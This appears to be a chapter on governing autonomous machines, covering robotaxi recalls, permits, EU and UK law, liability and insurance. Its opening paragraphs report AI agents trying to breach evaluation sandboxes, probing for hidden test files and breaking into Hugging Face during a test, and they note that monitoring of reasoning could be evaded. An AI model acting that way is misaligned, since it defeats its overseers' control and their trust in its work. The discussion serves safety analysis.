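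The tasks that agents are given affect how often they try to breach the sandbox. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that had no acceptable way to give up kept trying to succeed by other means. OpenAI is now training its models to report that a task is broken or stop safely, which gives them something like a car's minimal-risk state. In terms of control gaps, this training raises the control the agent has, while the sandbox lowers the control it needs. The training also supports the sandbox, because an agent that gives up sooner makes fewer attempts to breach it. OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

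The most serious difference is that learning machines can adapt, whereas a hazard such as rain does not get better at misleading a drone's lidar. During training, the model mainly responsible for the July incident probed its surroundings for hidden files and test code more and more often, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this behaviour. A sandbox that contained one version may therefore fail to contain the next. Monitoring has a similar weakness, because it assumes that an agent's written reasoning reveals what it is about to do. If developers penalised every thought that set off the monitor, they might teach the model to write more innocent thoughts without changing what it does.

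Engineers who protect computers from human attackers have always had to assume that the threat will change. They consider how often components fail by chance, but they also repeatedly attack their own defences to find out whether an intelligent opponent could get through. OpenAI plans to do this continuously, using its own models as simulated attackers. Such tests can find weaknesses in a sandbox before an agent does, but passing them shows only that the sandbox can withstand the attackers used in the tests.

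Some classical barriers remain effective because they give the agent little to exploit. Disconnecting the agent's computer from the network protects the internet better than filtering its connection, but it also prevents the agent from doing any job that requires the internet. For agents that must have access, the older principle of using different kinds of barrier still applies, but engineers can no longer reliably calculate the overall failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of the individual barriers.

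## Regulation of where and how machines may operate

Engineers can protect the internet from an AI agent by disconnecting the agent's computer, and a regulator can similarly limit the risk from a driverless car by closing certain roads to it. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running its driverless cars on the state's freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department called the cars an imminent hazard to public safety. The order reduced how much control the cars needed to operate safely, without improving their ability to recognise cones, because a car that stays on city streets never meets a closed freeway lane at full speed.

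Regulation is social control through binding public rules, backed by permits, inspections and recalls. It usually depends on people's compliance, but a company ordered to keep its robotaxis off freeways can program the whole fleet to avoid them, which quickly turns the legal order into a functional barrier. The order may also create a risk that the control-gap theory leaves out, because some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now ride with a human driver, who may be more dangerous. A ban therefore reduces the risk from Waymo's cars but not necessarily the total risk on the road.

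### Six instruments

Regulators have six main ways of controlling a machine's risk. A design rule prescribes what the machine must have, such as a brake pedal. A performance standard prescribes what it must be able to do, such as stop within a certain distance, and lets the manufacturer decide how. Approval before sale requires an authority to examine each model first. A permit allows the machine to work only in stated places or conditions, much as aviation rules do for drones. Incident reporting requires the company to tell the regulator what has gone wrong, and a recall requires it to repair machines already in use.

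Each of these requires the regulator to know something different.

| Instrument | What the regulator has to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Design rule | Which parts make the machine safe | Before manufacturers design it |
| Performance standard | What the machine must be able to do, and how to test that | Before manufacturers finish the design |
| Approval before sale | Whether this model is safe enough | Before the first sale, and after major changes |
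| Permit | Which places and conditions the machine can handle | Before each extension |
| Incident reporting | Which events are early signs of danger | Before they happen, so that companies record them |
| Recall | What the defect is, and whether the repair works | Once the machine is in use |

The instruments at the top protect people earliest but require the most foresight. Design rules also become outdated. The 1995 American standard for car brakes requires a foot pedal, but a driverless car has nobody to press it, and a passenger might step on it by mistake. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a proposal by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to drop the pedal requirement for cars without manual controls. The required stopping distance would stay the same, but testers would measure it from when the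 software sends the braking command instead of when a foot presses the pedal.

That change removes a useless part and keeps its function. It also shows how little a performance standard may cover. The Uber car in Tempe had good brakes, but its software used them too late. A brake standard measures what happens after the command to brake, so it doesn't cover whether the software gives that command at all, which is often where the danger in a driverless car lies.

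Design rules remain useful where other people have to recognise the machine, because markings are of little help if every company chooses its own colour. In October 2026 NHTSA proposed that any lamps marking a car as self-driving should be cyan and in a standard position, though manufacturers would not have to fit them. According to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), the agency thinks such lamps would also help police officers and fire crews.

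### The Zoox exemption

American car makers certify that their own cars meet the federal standards and do not need approval before sale. NHTSA investigates if it suspects that a car doesn't comply. In June 2022, Amazon's Zoox certified a driverless car with two facing rows of seats and no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA thought from publicly available material that the car might break several standards, and InsideEVs reported that the agency's inspection found multiple violations. In 2025 NHTSA let Zoox demonstrate the car on public roads under conditions that, according to the agency, ruled out paid rides.

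The commercial exemption came on 31 July 2026 and runs for two years. NHTSA (2026) waived parts of eight standards on windscreen defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, glazing, interior impacts and crash protection. It first had to find that the car was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 cars a year. It must report crashes and cases where a car stops in the wrong place, publish maps of where the cars run, and keep its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in Hindustan Times' *No driver, not even a steering wheel* that the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems.

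Morrison was confident about the equipment but said that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the driving software would "operate appropriately". As part of the exemption, NHTSA will therefore issue Operational Authorizations, which it can update and widen as the technology matures. This gives the federal government something close to a permitting power, which American vehicle law has otherwise left to the states. Zoox still needs state permission. Levin explains in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* that two separate California agencies must approve a paid service.

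NHTSA could attach conditions to Zoox's driving because Zoox needed an exemption from federal rules on wipers and pedals. Waymo puts its system into cars with ordinary controls, so it needed no such exemption. Oddly, Zoox therefore faces closer federal oversight of its software than Waymo, which has by far the larger fleet.

### Tests of behaviour and the letter on emergency scenes

As of December 2026, no federal standard specifies how a driverless car must drive. NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Morrison told Stillman (*US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*) that manufacturers should be able to know with certainty whether their vehicles meet the requirements. The agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium of industry members and other experts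 that will gather data for the standards.

A test that gives the same result every time offers manufacturers certainty, but it needs a fixed scene, such as a dummy that steps out 20 metres ahead, and developers can train a car to pass it. It is much harder to write a test for a person at the kerb who may or may not be about to cross, for the same reason that engineers could not write a rule for this situation. Tests are better suited to situations that everybody can name in advance, such as a school bus with its stop arm out or a street full of fire engines.

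On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of the cars interfering with emergency services. According to Mondaq's (2026) summary of the letter, cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. NHTSA called this a functional insufficiency, meaning a weakness in the design rather than a malfunction. The wording matters legally because NHTSA is treating the behaviour as a defect.

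But the letter named no company and set no standard. The agency asked developers to bring solutions to meetings it wanted to schedule by the end of July, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those who did nothing. Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a bill that would require companies to run a 24-hour emergency hotline with a 30-second response standard. Officials could also send a "geofence notice" ordering cars out of an area for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply. The geofence provision would be a hybrid measure, since the law would require a software fence that officials could switch on.

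A fence of this kind works better for a burning building than for a moving hazard, because two minutes is a long time on a freeway. On 6 November a Waymo car on a San Francisco freeway tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several officers had to block it with their vehicles and that the police had no communication with the company about it. A hotline might have helped, but a car that recognised that the officers were holding back traffic would have protected them best.

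### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, it described one case in Georgia in which the car drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off.

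Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its engineers had programmed the cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. This did no harm until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes registered the car as being in the bus's way and moved it on. Neither feature was dangerous alone. This resembles the pattern Perrow described, though here engineers found the interaction within weeks.

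The first known event was on 22 September. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix that kept the software from prioritizing the bus's progress over remaining stopped. On 10 December, it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions.

By then there were reports that the fix had not worked. The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district had documented 19 in all, and it asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while children were arriving and leaving. The NTSB is examining further cases from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had been adequate, because most of the incidents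 had happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

A regulator can use the formula for failure-free miles to estimate how long it would have to wait to judge such a repair. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, and the 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, a rate of roughly 0.84 per million miles. Two weeks without a citation would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate had fallen at all. Showing that it had fallen by nine-tenths would take about 36 million miles without a citation, or 18 weeks of school term. Waymo filed the recall just over three weeks after finishing the installation.

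By the same reasoning, the absence of citations since March is fairly good evidence for the later improvements, because Waymo's fleet has driven well over 36 million miles since then, even excluding the summer holidays. The evidence is weaker if the police have become less willing to write citations, and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody notices it.

The district's request to keep cars away from schools at certain hours would have lowered the control the cars needed, whatever the cause of the problem. A software repair instead raises the control a car has, and it helps only if the engineers have found the right cause, or all of the causes if there are several. Under the district's request, Waymo's passengers would have lost some trips for a few hours a day, which seems a small loss while nobody could yet tell whether the repair worked.

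### The construction zones

The problems on freeways lasted longer. The table draws on Waymo's first filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), and on an account of its second filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, six times | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures |
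| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| June | | Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated them from 16 to 29 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes eight times | Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November |
| 9 November | Entered closed lanes three more times | Waymo added restrictions, and California banned driverless freeway operation on 11 November |
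| 19 November | | Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, with the final repair still in development |

Waymo traced the May events to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. It also let remote staff do more to help. The company said that none of the events injured anyone.

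The update reached the whole fleet in two weeks because Waymo owns its cars and can change all of them remotely. An ordinary recall takes far longer, since the manufacturer has to write to thousands of owners and some never bring the car in. But a quick recall does not necessarily fix the problem, and when updates are easy to send, a company may be tempted to treat each failure as resolved once it has sent one.

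The partial restriction of 6 November also failed within three days. Waymo had tried to keep its cars away from places where lanes might be closed. Unlike a ban on all freeways, this requires knowing where those places are. Something similar seems to have happened with flooded roads. NHTSA (2026) recorded that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April as an interim remedy for cars that drove into standing water, but Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. A limit on where a machine may go is most dependable when the boundary is easy to recognise, even if it excludes some places where the machine would have been safe.

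California's order was similarly simple but much narrower than closing the service. Waymo kept running on surface streets, where it had a good record. According to Freedom Bunker, the department can impose such targeted restrictions because of rules it adopted in April 2026. The order has no end date. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that it stays in force until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo also suspended freeway service in its other markets, which California had no power to require.

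On the same day as the second closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another about police officers directing traffic by hand. In May one of its cars had stopped at an officer's signal, but other vehicles then passed in front and hid the officer. As in Tempe, the software lost something it had already detected, in this case the officer's instruction. When the junction looked clear, the car drove on and hit a vehicle that had been out of view. Waymo had finished updating the cars by 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

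Waymo can have these failures and still have a low rate of injury crashes, because road workers are another small group, and an average can hide the risk to them. The department in California acted on a repeated behaviour without waiting for a casualty, as the idea of a latent control gap implies regulators should.

### Approval before sale in Britain and under UN rules

Countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations require an authority to approve a type of car before anyone sells it. UN Regulation 157 has applied to automated lane keeping since 2021. At first it allowed cars to drive themselves at up to 60 kilometres an hour on motorway-like roads, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130. In January 2026 a UN working party approved the draft of a much broader regulation on automated driving and sent it on for adoption. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's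 safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after sale.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires ministers to authorise a vehicle as self-driving before it may drive itself, and a named company is then responsible for how it drives. A service with nobody in charge inside the car needs a licensed operator as well. Most of this is not yet in force. The government announced in 2025 that it would allow pilots of taxi-like services from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

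Prior approval alone would probably not have prevented Waymo's failures with school buses. Cars examined by an authority in July 2025 would have behaved well, because the fault arrived with the software release of 20 August. UN rules require manufacturers to manage software updates and to return to the authority when an update affects what it approved. But someone must first realise that a change in how the software predicts traffic affects how the cars respond to school buses, and Waymo did not. Approval would therefore have to include a fixed set of tests for every release.

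The construction zones are a better case for requiring approval. Lane closures on freeways are predictable, and an examiner could have asked for evidence that the cars recognised them before Waymo took passengers there. This would delay each release, but testing a short list of ordinary situations in simulation and on a track would take weeks at most. The tests would catch many of the problems that American regulators have been learning about from videos.

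### Binding rules for AI systems

The European Union's AI Act covers many kinds of software but leaves cars largely to vehicle law. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, do not apply yet. They require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight before a system goes on the market. An amending law has delayed them from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

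The delay was partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The EU had decided what it required of high-risk systems before anyone had settled how to measure it. NHTSA, by contrast, is still working out what to measure in driverless cars, which are already carrying the public.

American states have mostly started by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 is among the state laws that rely on audits. Audits reduce how much the regulator has to know, because an outside examiner checks the company's claims, but someone still has to decide what the auditor should look for. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own safety plan will pass a company that follows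 a poor one.

None of these laws closely resembles a freeway ban. A car is in one place at a time and the police can see it, while an agent can act on computers in several countries within a minute. The nearest equivalent would be a limit on which systems an agent may reach or which tasks it may perform. Rules that start at release can also come too late. The European duties for high-risk systems take effect when a company sells the system or puts it into service, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test.

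### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, nobody in 1900 could have predicted that private cars would lead to suburbs reachable only by driving, where people now can't easily do without them. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He recommended choosing options that people can correct at low cost when they turn out to be wrong.

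Regulators can try to follow that advice by issuing permits in stages. They let a few machines operate in easy conditions, watch them, and widen the permit if they do well. This keeps mistakes small and lets regulators learn about the machines before people depend on them.

The California freeway ban is evidence that restricting where machines operate can work. Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week, a scale at which Collingridge might have expected the regulator to be unable to act. The regulator could still bar it from freeways within days of a new incident, while the rest of the service continued.

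How much regulators can learn from a stage depends on how common the harm is. In late 2025 Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars drove about 650 miles a week each. If Zoox deployed all 2,500 cars on the first day of its exemption and another 2,500 a year later, and each car drove as much as a Waymo, they would cover about 255 million miles in two years. The most important question is whether the cars kill more often than human drivers, and showing that they don't would take 275 million miles without a death. Even on these generous assumptions, the exemption would expire first. A few days' driving by the full fleet, however, would be enough to compare its rate of minor crashes with the human rate. Staged permits can therefore resolve the dilemma for frequent failures, but only partly for rare ones.

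A stage also has to last until there is enough evidence to judge it. On 21 November 2025 California greatly enlarged the area where Waymo could operate, adding Sacramento and most of southern California, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reported. Waymo had finished installing its school-bus fix only four days earlier, too recently for anyone to know whether it worked. Waymo did not immediately start service in all of the new area, so the harm may have been slight. Still, a permit loses most of its value as an experiment if it is expanded on the company's timetable. The regulator could avoid this by specifying in advance what would justify the next stage, for example 36 million miles without a school-bus violation.

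By contrast, a new rule in the July package lets the head of NHTSA extend an exemption to vehicles built before the exemption took effect, according to the agency. An innovative company can therefore keep its factories running while it waits for a decision. But the regulator may then have to decide about thousands of finished cars, when a refusal will cost far more than it would have at the design stage.

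Regulators have even less control over where and how AI models operate. A company can limit access to a model on its own servers and widen it in steps, but once it publishes the model for anyone to download, no regulator can recall the copies.

### Whose facts, and whose rules

Permits and recalls depend on accurate information, and most of it comes from the companies. Waymo found the first school-bus event through its own monitoring, diagnosed the cause, identified the affected cars and decided what would count as a fix. NHTSA has no fleet of its own and cannot inspect a neural network the way it inspects a brake line. The company is the best source of this information, but reporting a problem can lead to restrictions on its own operations.

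Outsiders did most of the checking in these cases. A school district counted the buses that Waymo's cars had passed, and its count reached NHTSA before the company filed its recall. Topka, who heads NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, used the count to ask Waymo whether it had stopped driving near schools at the times the district had named. Other evidence came from police citations and from passers-by with phones. Outsiders can catch failures that happen in public, but they would not notice a sensor fault that the software corrected at the last moment, though such near misses are often the best early warning.

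The British Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or to give false or misleading safety information, and senior managers can be liable. These penalties are better at deterring companies from lying than from failing to look for safety issues. A regulator can reduce that problem by specifying which events a company must record, as NHTSA did when it told Zoox to report inappropriate stops as well as crashes.

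An agency's dependence on companies for data can lead to regulatory capture, where the agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Even without corruption, if only the companies understand the technology, the agency will tend to see problems their way, and its staff may hope to work for them later. Hunton (2026), a law firm's briefing for the industry, recommends the new consortium as a chance "to define standards for NHTSA rather than wait for NHTSA to impose them". Engineers who have built these systems should help define the standards, but tests written mainly by manufacturers may focus on what their cars already do well.

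NHTSA also wants both to speed up deployment and to police it, and these aims can conflict. In 2026 it reopened the question of the school-bus repair and told the whole industry that blocking ambulances was unacceptable, which doesn't look like regulatory capture. But the strongest action against Waymo came from a state, and in July the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for a voluntary federal programme that would override state laws. He also asked for mandatory safety management and national data-sharing. A single national rule would spare companies from dealing with fifty different sets of state rules, but it would also leave people with one regulator instead of several, so no other regulator could step in if that one was slow.

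### People who cannot intervene

Requiring a person who can take over is a common way to make a machine look acceptable on paper. Uber had such a rule in Tempe, but one of its test cars still struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in 2018. Such a rule can also do harm, because it gives the regulator a reason to let the machine operate in conditions it cannot handle and gives everyone else a person to blame.

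Some newer rules take account of this. UN Regulation 157 gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. If the driver does not respond, for example because they are asleep, the car begins to stop by itself. Under the British Act, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself. The EU's high-risk duties, once they apply, will require designers to make oversight effective and to guard against people trusting the machine too much, though it is less clear how an inspector would check the second duty.

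Remote staff have the same difficulty. At 65 mph a car travels about 29 metres a second, so if a remote worker needs five seconds to make sense of the video, the car will be 145 metres further into the construction zone before she can help. Slowing the car first, as Waymo's June update does, gives her a better chance. But remote staff can make mistakes even when the car has stopped. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus and then drove on because a remote agent had wrongly confirmed that it could. NHTSA requires Zoox's remote operators to be in the United States, which makes them easier to question after an accident but doesn't help them act sooner to prevent one.

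Before counting a human operator as a safeguard, a regulator should ask for the same evidence it would for an emergency brake. The evidence should show how much time the operator has to respond and how often operators respond correctly in that time. The company can measure this by staging failures during ordinary shifts. If operators usually miss the failures, the regulator should set the permit's conditions as though no one were supervising the machine.

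## Liability and insurance

A regulator can set conditions only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, also applies to the rest. Suppose a manufacturer discovers that its delivery drone misjudges its height over fresh snow. Even if no rule covers this problem, a manufacturer that expects to pay for the injuries has a reason to add a second sensor or stop flying in snow, whichever costs less. The prospect of paying can therefore make enablers close a control gap that nobody in government knows about.

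Companies pay damages only after an injury, so liability lowers risk only to the extent that they expect to pay. Their expectation depends on what the law requires a victim to prove, whether victims are likely to sue, and whether the company could afford the damages.

### Who pays when nobody was driving

The economist Steven Shavell (2008) distinguishes two basic rules in *Liability for Accidents*. Under negligence, whoever causes harm pays only if they took less care than the courts require, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. Negligence is the usual rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Under European product liability law, the victim has to show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

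In a simple model, negligence and strict liability lead to the same precautions, because a company that must either meet the courts' standard of care or pay for the harm will normally meet the standard. But under negligence, a careful company does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it may operate too much. If each trip by a driverless shuttle earns $3 and causes $4 of expected harm even with all due care, the company will run the shuttle under negligence but not under strict liability.

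Negligence also covers only the precautions that a court can assess, and Shavell mentions research and development as hard to include. A court can tell whether a company replaced a worn brake, but it can hardly judge whether the company should have spent another year improving how its software detects pedestrians. Strict liability leaves that decision to the company and makes it pay if it decides badly. This is a good argument for applying strict liability to machines that learn.

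When a bus driver carelessly runs someone over, English law makes the employer pay even if the employer did nothing wrong. Burton and colleagues point out that this rule, called vicarious liability, no longer applies when there is no driver. It depends on an employee committing a legal wrong, and a machine cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. The table shows the options that remain for a pedestrian injured by a driverless shuttle. The last row is a possible reform, not the general rule in England.

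| Claim | What the pedestrian has to show | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | A careless employee caused the injury | Nobody, since there was no driver |
| Negligence by the shuttle company | It chose, maintained or monitored the shuttle carelessly | The shuttle company |
| Negligence by the manufacturer | It designed or tested the shuttle carelessly | The manufacturer |
| Product liability | The shuttle was defective | The manufacturer |
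| Strict liability for operating it | The shuttle caused the injury | The shuttle company |

A shuttle company that followed the manufacturer's instructions was probably not careless. Claims against the manufacturer are difficult too. Britain's product liability law dates from 1987 and probably does not cover software unless it comes on a physical medium. A manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after the sale, or if nobody could have discovered it with the knowledge available at the time. Both defences help the maker of a machine that keeps learning after it is sold.

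Burton and colleagues conclude that the law gives companies a reason to replace employees with machines even where the machines are more dangerous. They propose treating the machine as if it were a person, solely to make its user liable whenever it does something that would have been a legal wrong if an employee had done it. This would restore the claim that injured people lose when a machine replaces an employee, but it would also judge machines by what a careful human could have done. The user of a shuttle with lidar may not be liable for hitting a pedestrian on an unlit road, even if the shuttle could easily have detected the pedestrian, because a careful human driver might have missed them.

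Under a 2018 British law, the insurer pays when a car that is driving itself causes an accident, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Taeihagh and Lim (2018), in *Governing autonomous vehicles*, found that Britain and Germany were unusual in having legislated on liability. The British law does not cover injuries caused by drones or warehouse robots.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

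In 2024 the European Union replaced its 1985 directive on defective products, which the British law of 1987 had implemented. Member states must write the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The old rules still cover earlier products, such as a drone sold in November 2026.

The revised directive removes several of the obstacles Burton and colleagues described. Software counts as a product however the customer receives it. A manufacturer is liable for a defect that arises after the sale if the cause is an update under its control or the lack of an update needed for safety. If a European manufacturer released an update like the one that led Waymo's cars to drive past school buses, it could no longer defend itself by saying the cars were safe when it sold them.

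The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, provided the victim shows that a defect is likely.

The directive does not cover all harm. Manufacturers can still plead that nobody could have discovered the defect, unless a member state removes that defence, so a person harmed by unforeseeable behaviour that a machine has learned may get no compensation. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, such as those from a trading agent that buys the wrong shares. It also does not cover harm from careless use of a sound product. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence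 claims involving AI easier, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Liability compared with safety regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared liability with regulation by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each method costs to administer.

Liability works better than regulation when the company understands the danger better than the regulator does. This is often true of machines that learn, because the company has the engineers and the records. But a regulator that collects reports from a whole industry may notice a danger that each company mistakes for an isolated incident. A company that underestimates a risk will also take too little care, however much it might have to pay in damages.

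A court cannot collect more than a company has, so a start-up with $4 million has nothing further to fear once the damages exceed that amount. Companies can also escape lawsuits when victims cannot identify them. The victim of a car crash usually knows whose car it was, but if an AI agent leaks someone's medical records, that person may never find out which company was running the agent.

Administrative costs are harder to compare. Courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors have to check safe companies as well as dangerous ones. But Shavell cites estimates that for every dollar a victim receives through a lawsuit, at least another dollar goes to legal and other costs.

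Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the first three considerations into a formula. Let x be what a company spends on precautions, p(x) the resulting probability of an accident, h the harm, y the company's assets and q the chance that the victim sues. The best outcome for society is the smallest possible value of

x + p(x)h

but a company that thinks only of its own costs will minimise

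x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the harm or the assets, whichever is less. Suppose that an accident would cause $10 million of harm, the company has $4 million, and the chance of a lawsuit is one half. A barrier that costs $30,000 a year would cut the yearly probability of an accident from 2 to 1 per cent.

| Yearly cost | Without the barrier | With the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | $0 | $30,000 |
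| Expected harm | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total for society** | **$200,000** | **$130,000** |
| Expected payment by the company | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total for the company** | **$40,000** | **$50,000** |

The barrier prevents $100,000 of harm but saves the company only $20,000, so the company does not install it. The company would install it if victims always sued, which would raise the saving to $40,000, or if the company could pay in full, which would raise it to $50,000. Rules that require machines to keep records can therefore strengthen liability, because a victim who can prove what happened is more likely to sue.

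A regulator could require the barrier, but only if it knew about it. It may also have to set one standard for companies that pose very different risks. In Shavell's numerical example, an accident could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, depending on the company, and the regulator cannot tell which companies are more dangerous. The best single rule requires each company to spend about $86 on precautions, which is too much for the safest and too little for the most dangerous. If companies have assets of $80,000 and face a 90 per cent chance of a lawsuit, the best legal minimum falls to $70, because most of them will choose to spend more than that. If they have assets of $60,000 and face a 50 per cent chance of a lawsuit, none would spend more than the $86 minimum, so liability adds nothing.

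The case for a low legal minimum depends on liability still giving companies a reason to exceed it. Shavell notes that complying with a regulation does not generally protect a company from liability. But Burton and colleagues explain that compliance is usually evidence that the company was not negligent, and that it makes a product defect hard to establish. A weak safety standard can therefore reduce the liability that was supposed to make up for its weakness.

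### How compulsory insurance changes the calculation

Suppose the law requires the company in the example to carry insurance for the full $10 million. The insurer can expect to pay 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $100,000 a year, without the barrier and $50,000 with it. If the premium reflects the difference, the barrier saves the company $50,000 a year and is worth installing. A victim who sues also receives the full $10 million instead of the company's last $4 million.

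This works only if the insurer can tell whether the barrier is in place and in working order. Otherwise it has to charge the same premium either way, and the barrier saves the company nothing, compared with $20,000 if the company had no insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers often respond by making the customer pay part of each claim, but in this example the company's share would have to be at least $6 million before the barrier paid for itself, and the company has only $4 million, so the insurer needs to inspect the barrier.

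Even an accurate premium reflects only the claims that victims bring, so a $70,000 barrier would still be worth building for society but not for the company. Shavell proposes dividing the damages by the chance that the company will have to pay them. If that chance were one half, a court would award $20 million for $10 million of harm, and the company would on average pay for all the harm it caused. However, some American rules forbid insurance against punitive damages, so the company's limited assets could become a problem again.

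Setting the premium is difficult when a machine has hardly any record. An insurer can start from a similar activity, such as human driving, and give the machine's own record more weight as the miles accumulate. A common formula is

estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × benchmark rate

where Z = m / (m + k), m is the distance driven, and k is larger when the insurer expects new machines to differ less from the benchmark. Suppose that human-driven shuttles have 4 claims per million miles, a driverless fleet has had 1 per million, and k is 8 million miles. After 2 million miles, Z is 0.2 and the estimate is 3.4 claims per million. After 32 million miles, Z is 0.8 and the estimate is 1.6. A dangerous newcomer with 10 claims per million would start at an estimate of 5.2, so it would pay for only about half the harm it causes. Early premiums therefore do little to separate good machines from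 bad ones unless the insurer also examines the design.

Insurers probably have enough data to price ordinary robotaxi crashes, since Swiss Re had 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving to compare with human claims. Rare disasters are harder to insure because many machines can fail at once. If an insurer covers 1,000 drones, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a $100,000 claim, it expects to pay $1 million a year. If the drones fail independently, the bill will very rarely exceed $2 million. If one faulty update makes them all fail together, once in a century on average, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs $100 million when it happens. It must charge for keeping that money available, or limit its cover.

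Insurers can price coverage for a new machine reasonably well when it resembles something familiar, small claims are common, and one fault cannot affect the whole fleet. AI agents with wide access to other computers meet none of these conditions very well. If the law required insurance and no insurer offered it, the requirement would amount to a ban, and insurers would in effect decide whether anyone could use the machine.

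### Moral crumple zones

All these calculations assume that the cost of an accident reaches whoever could have prevented it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that blame often falls on the nearest human instead. She compared such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

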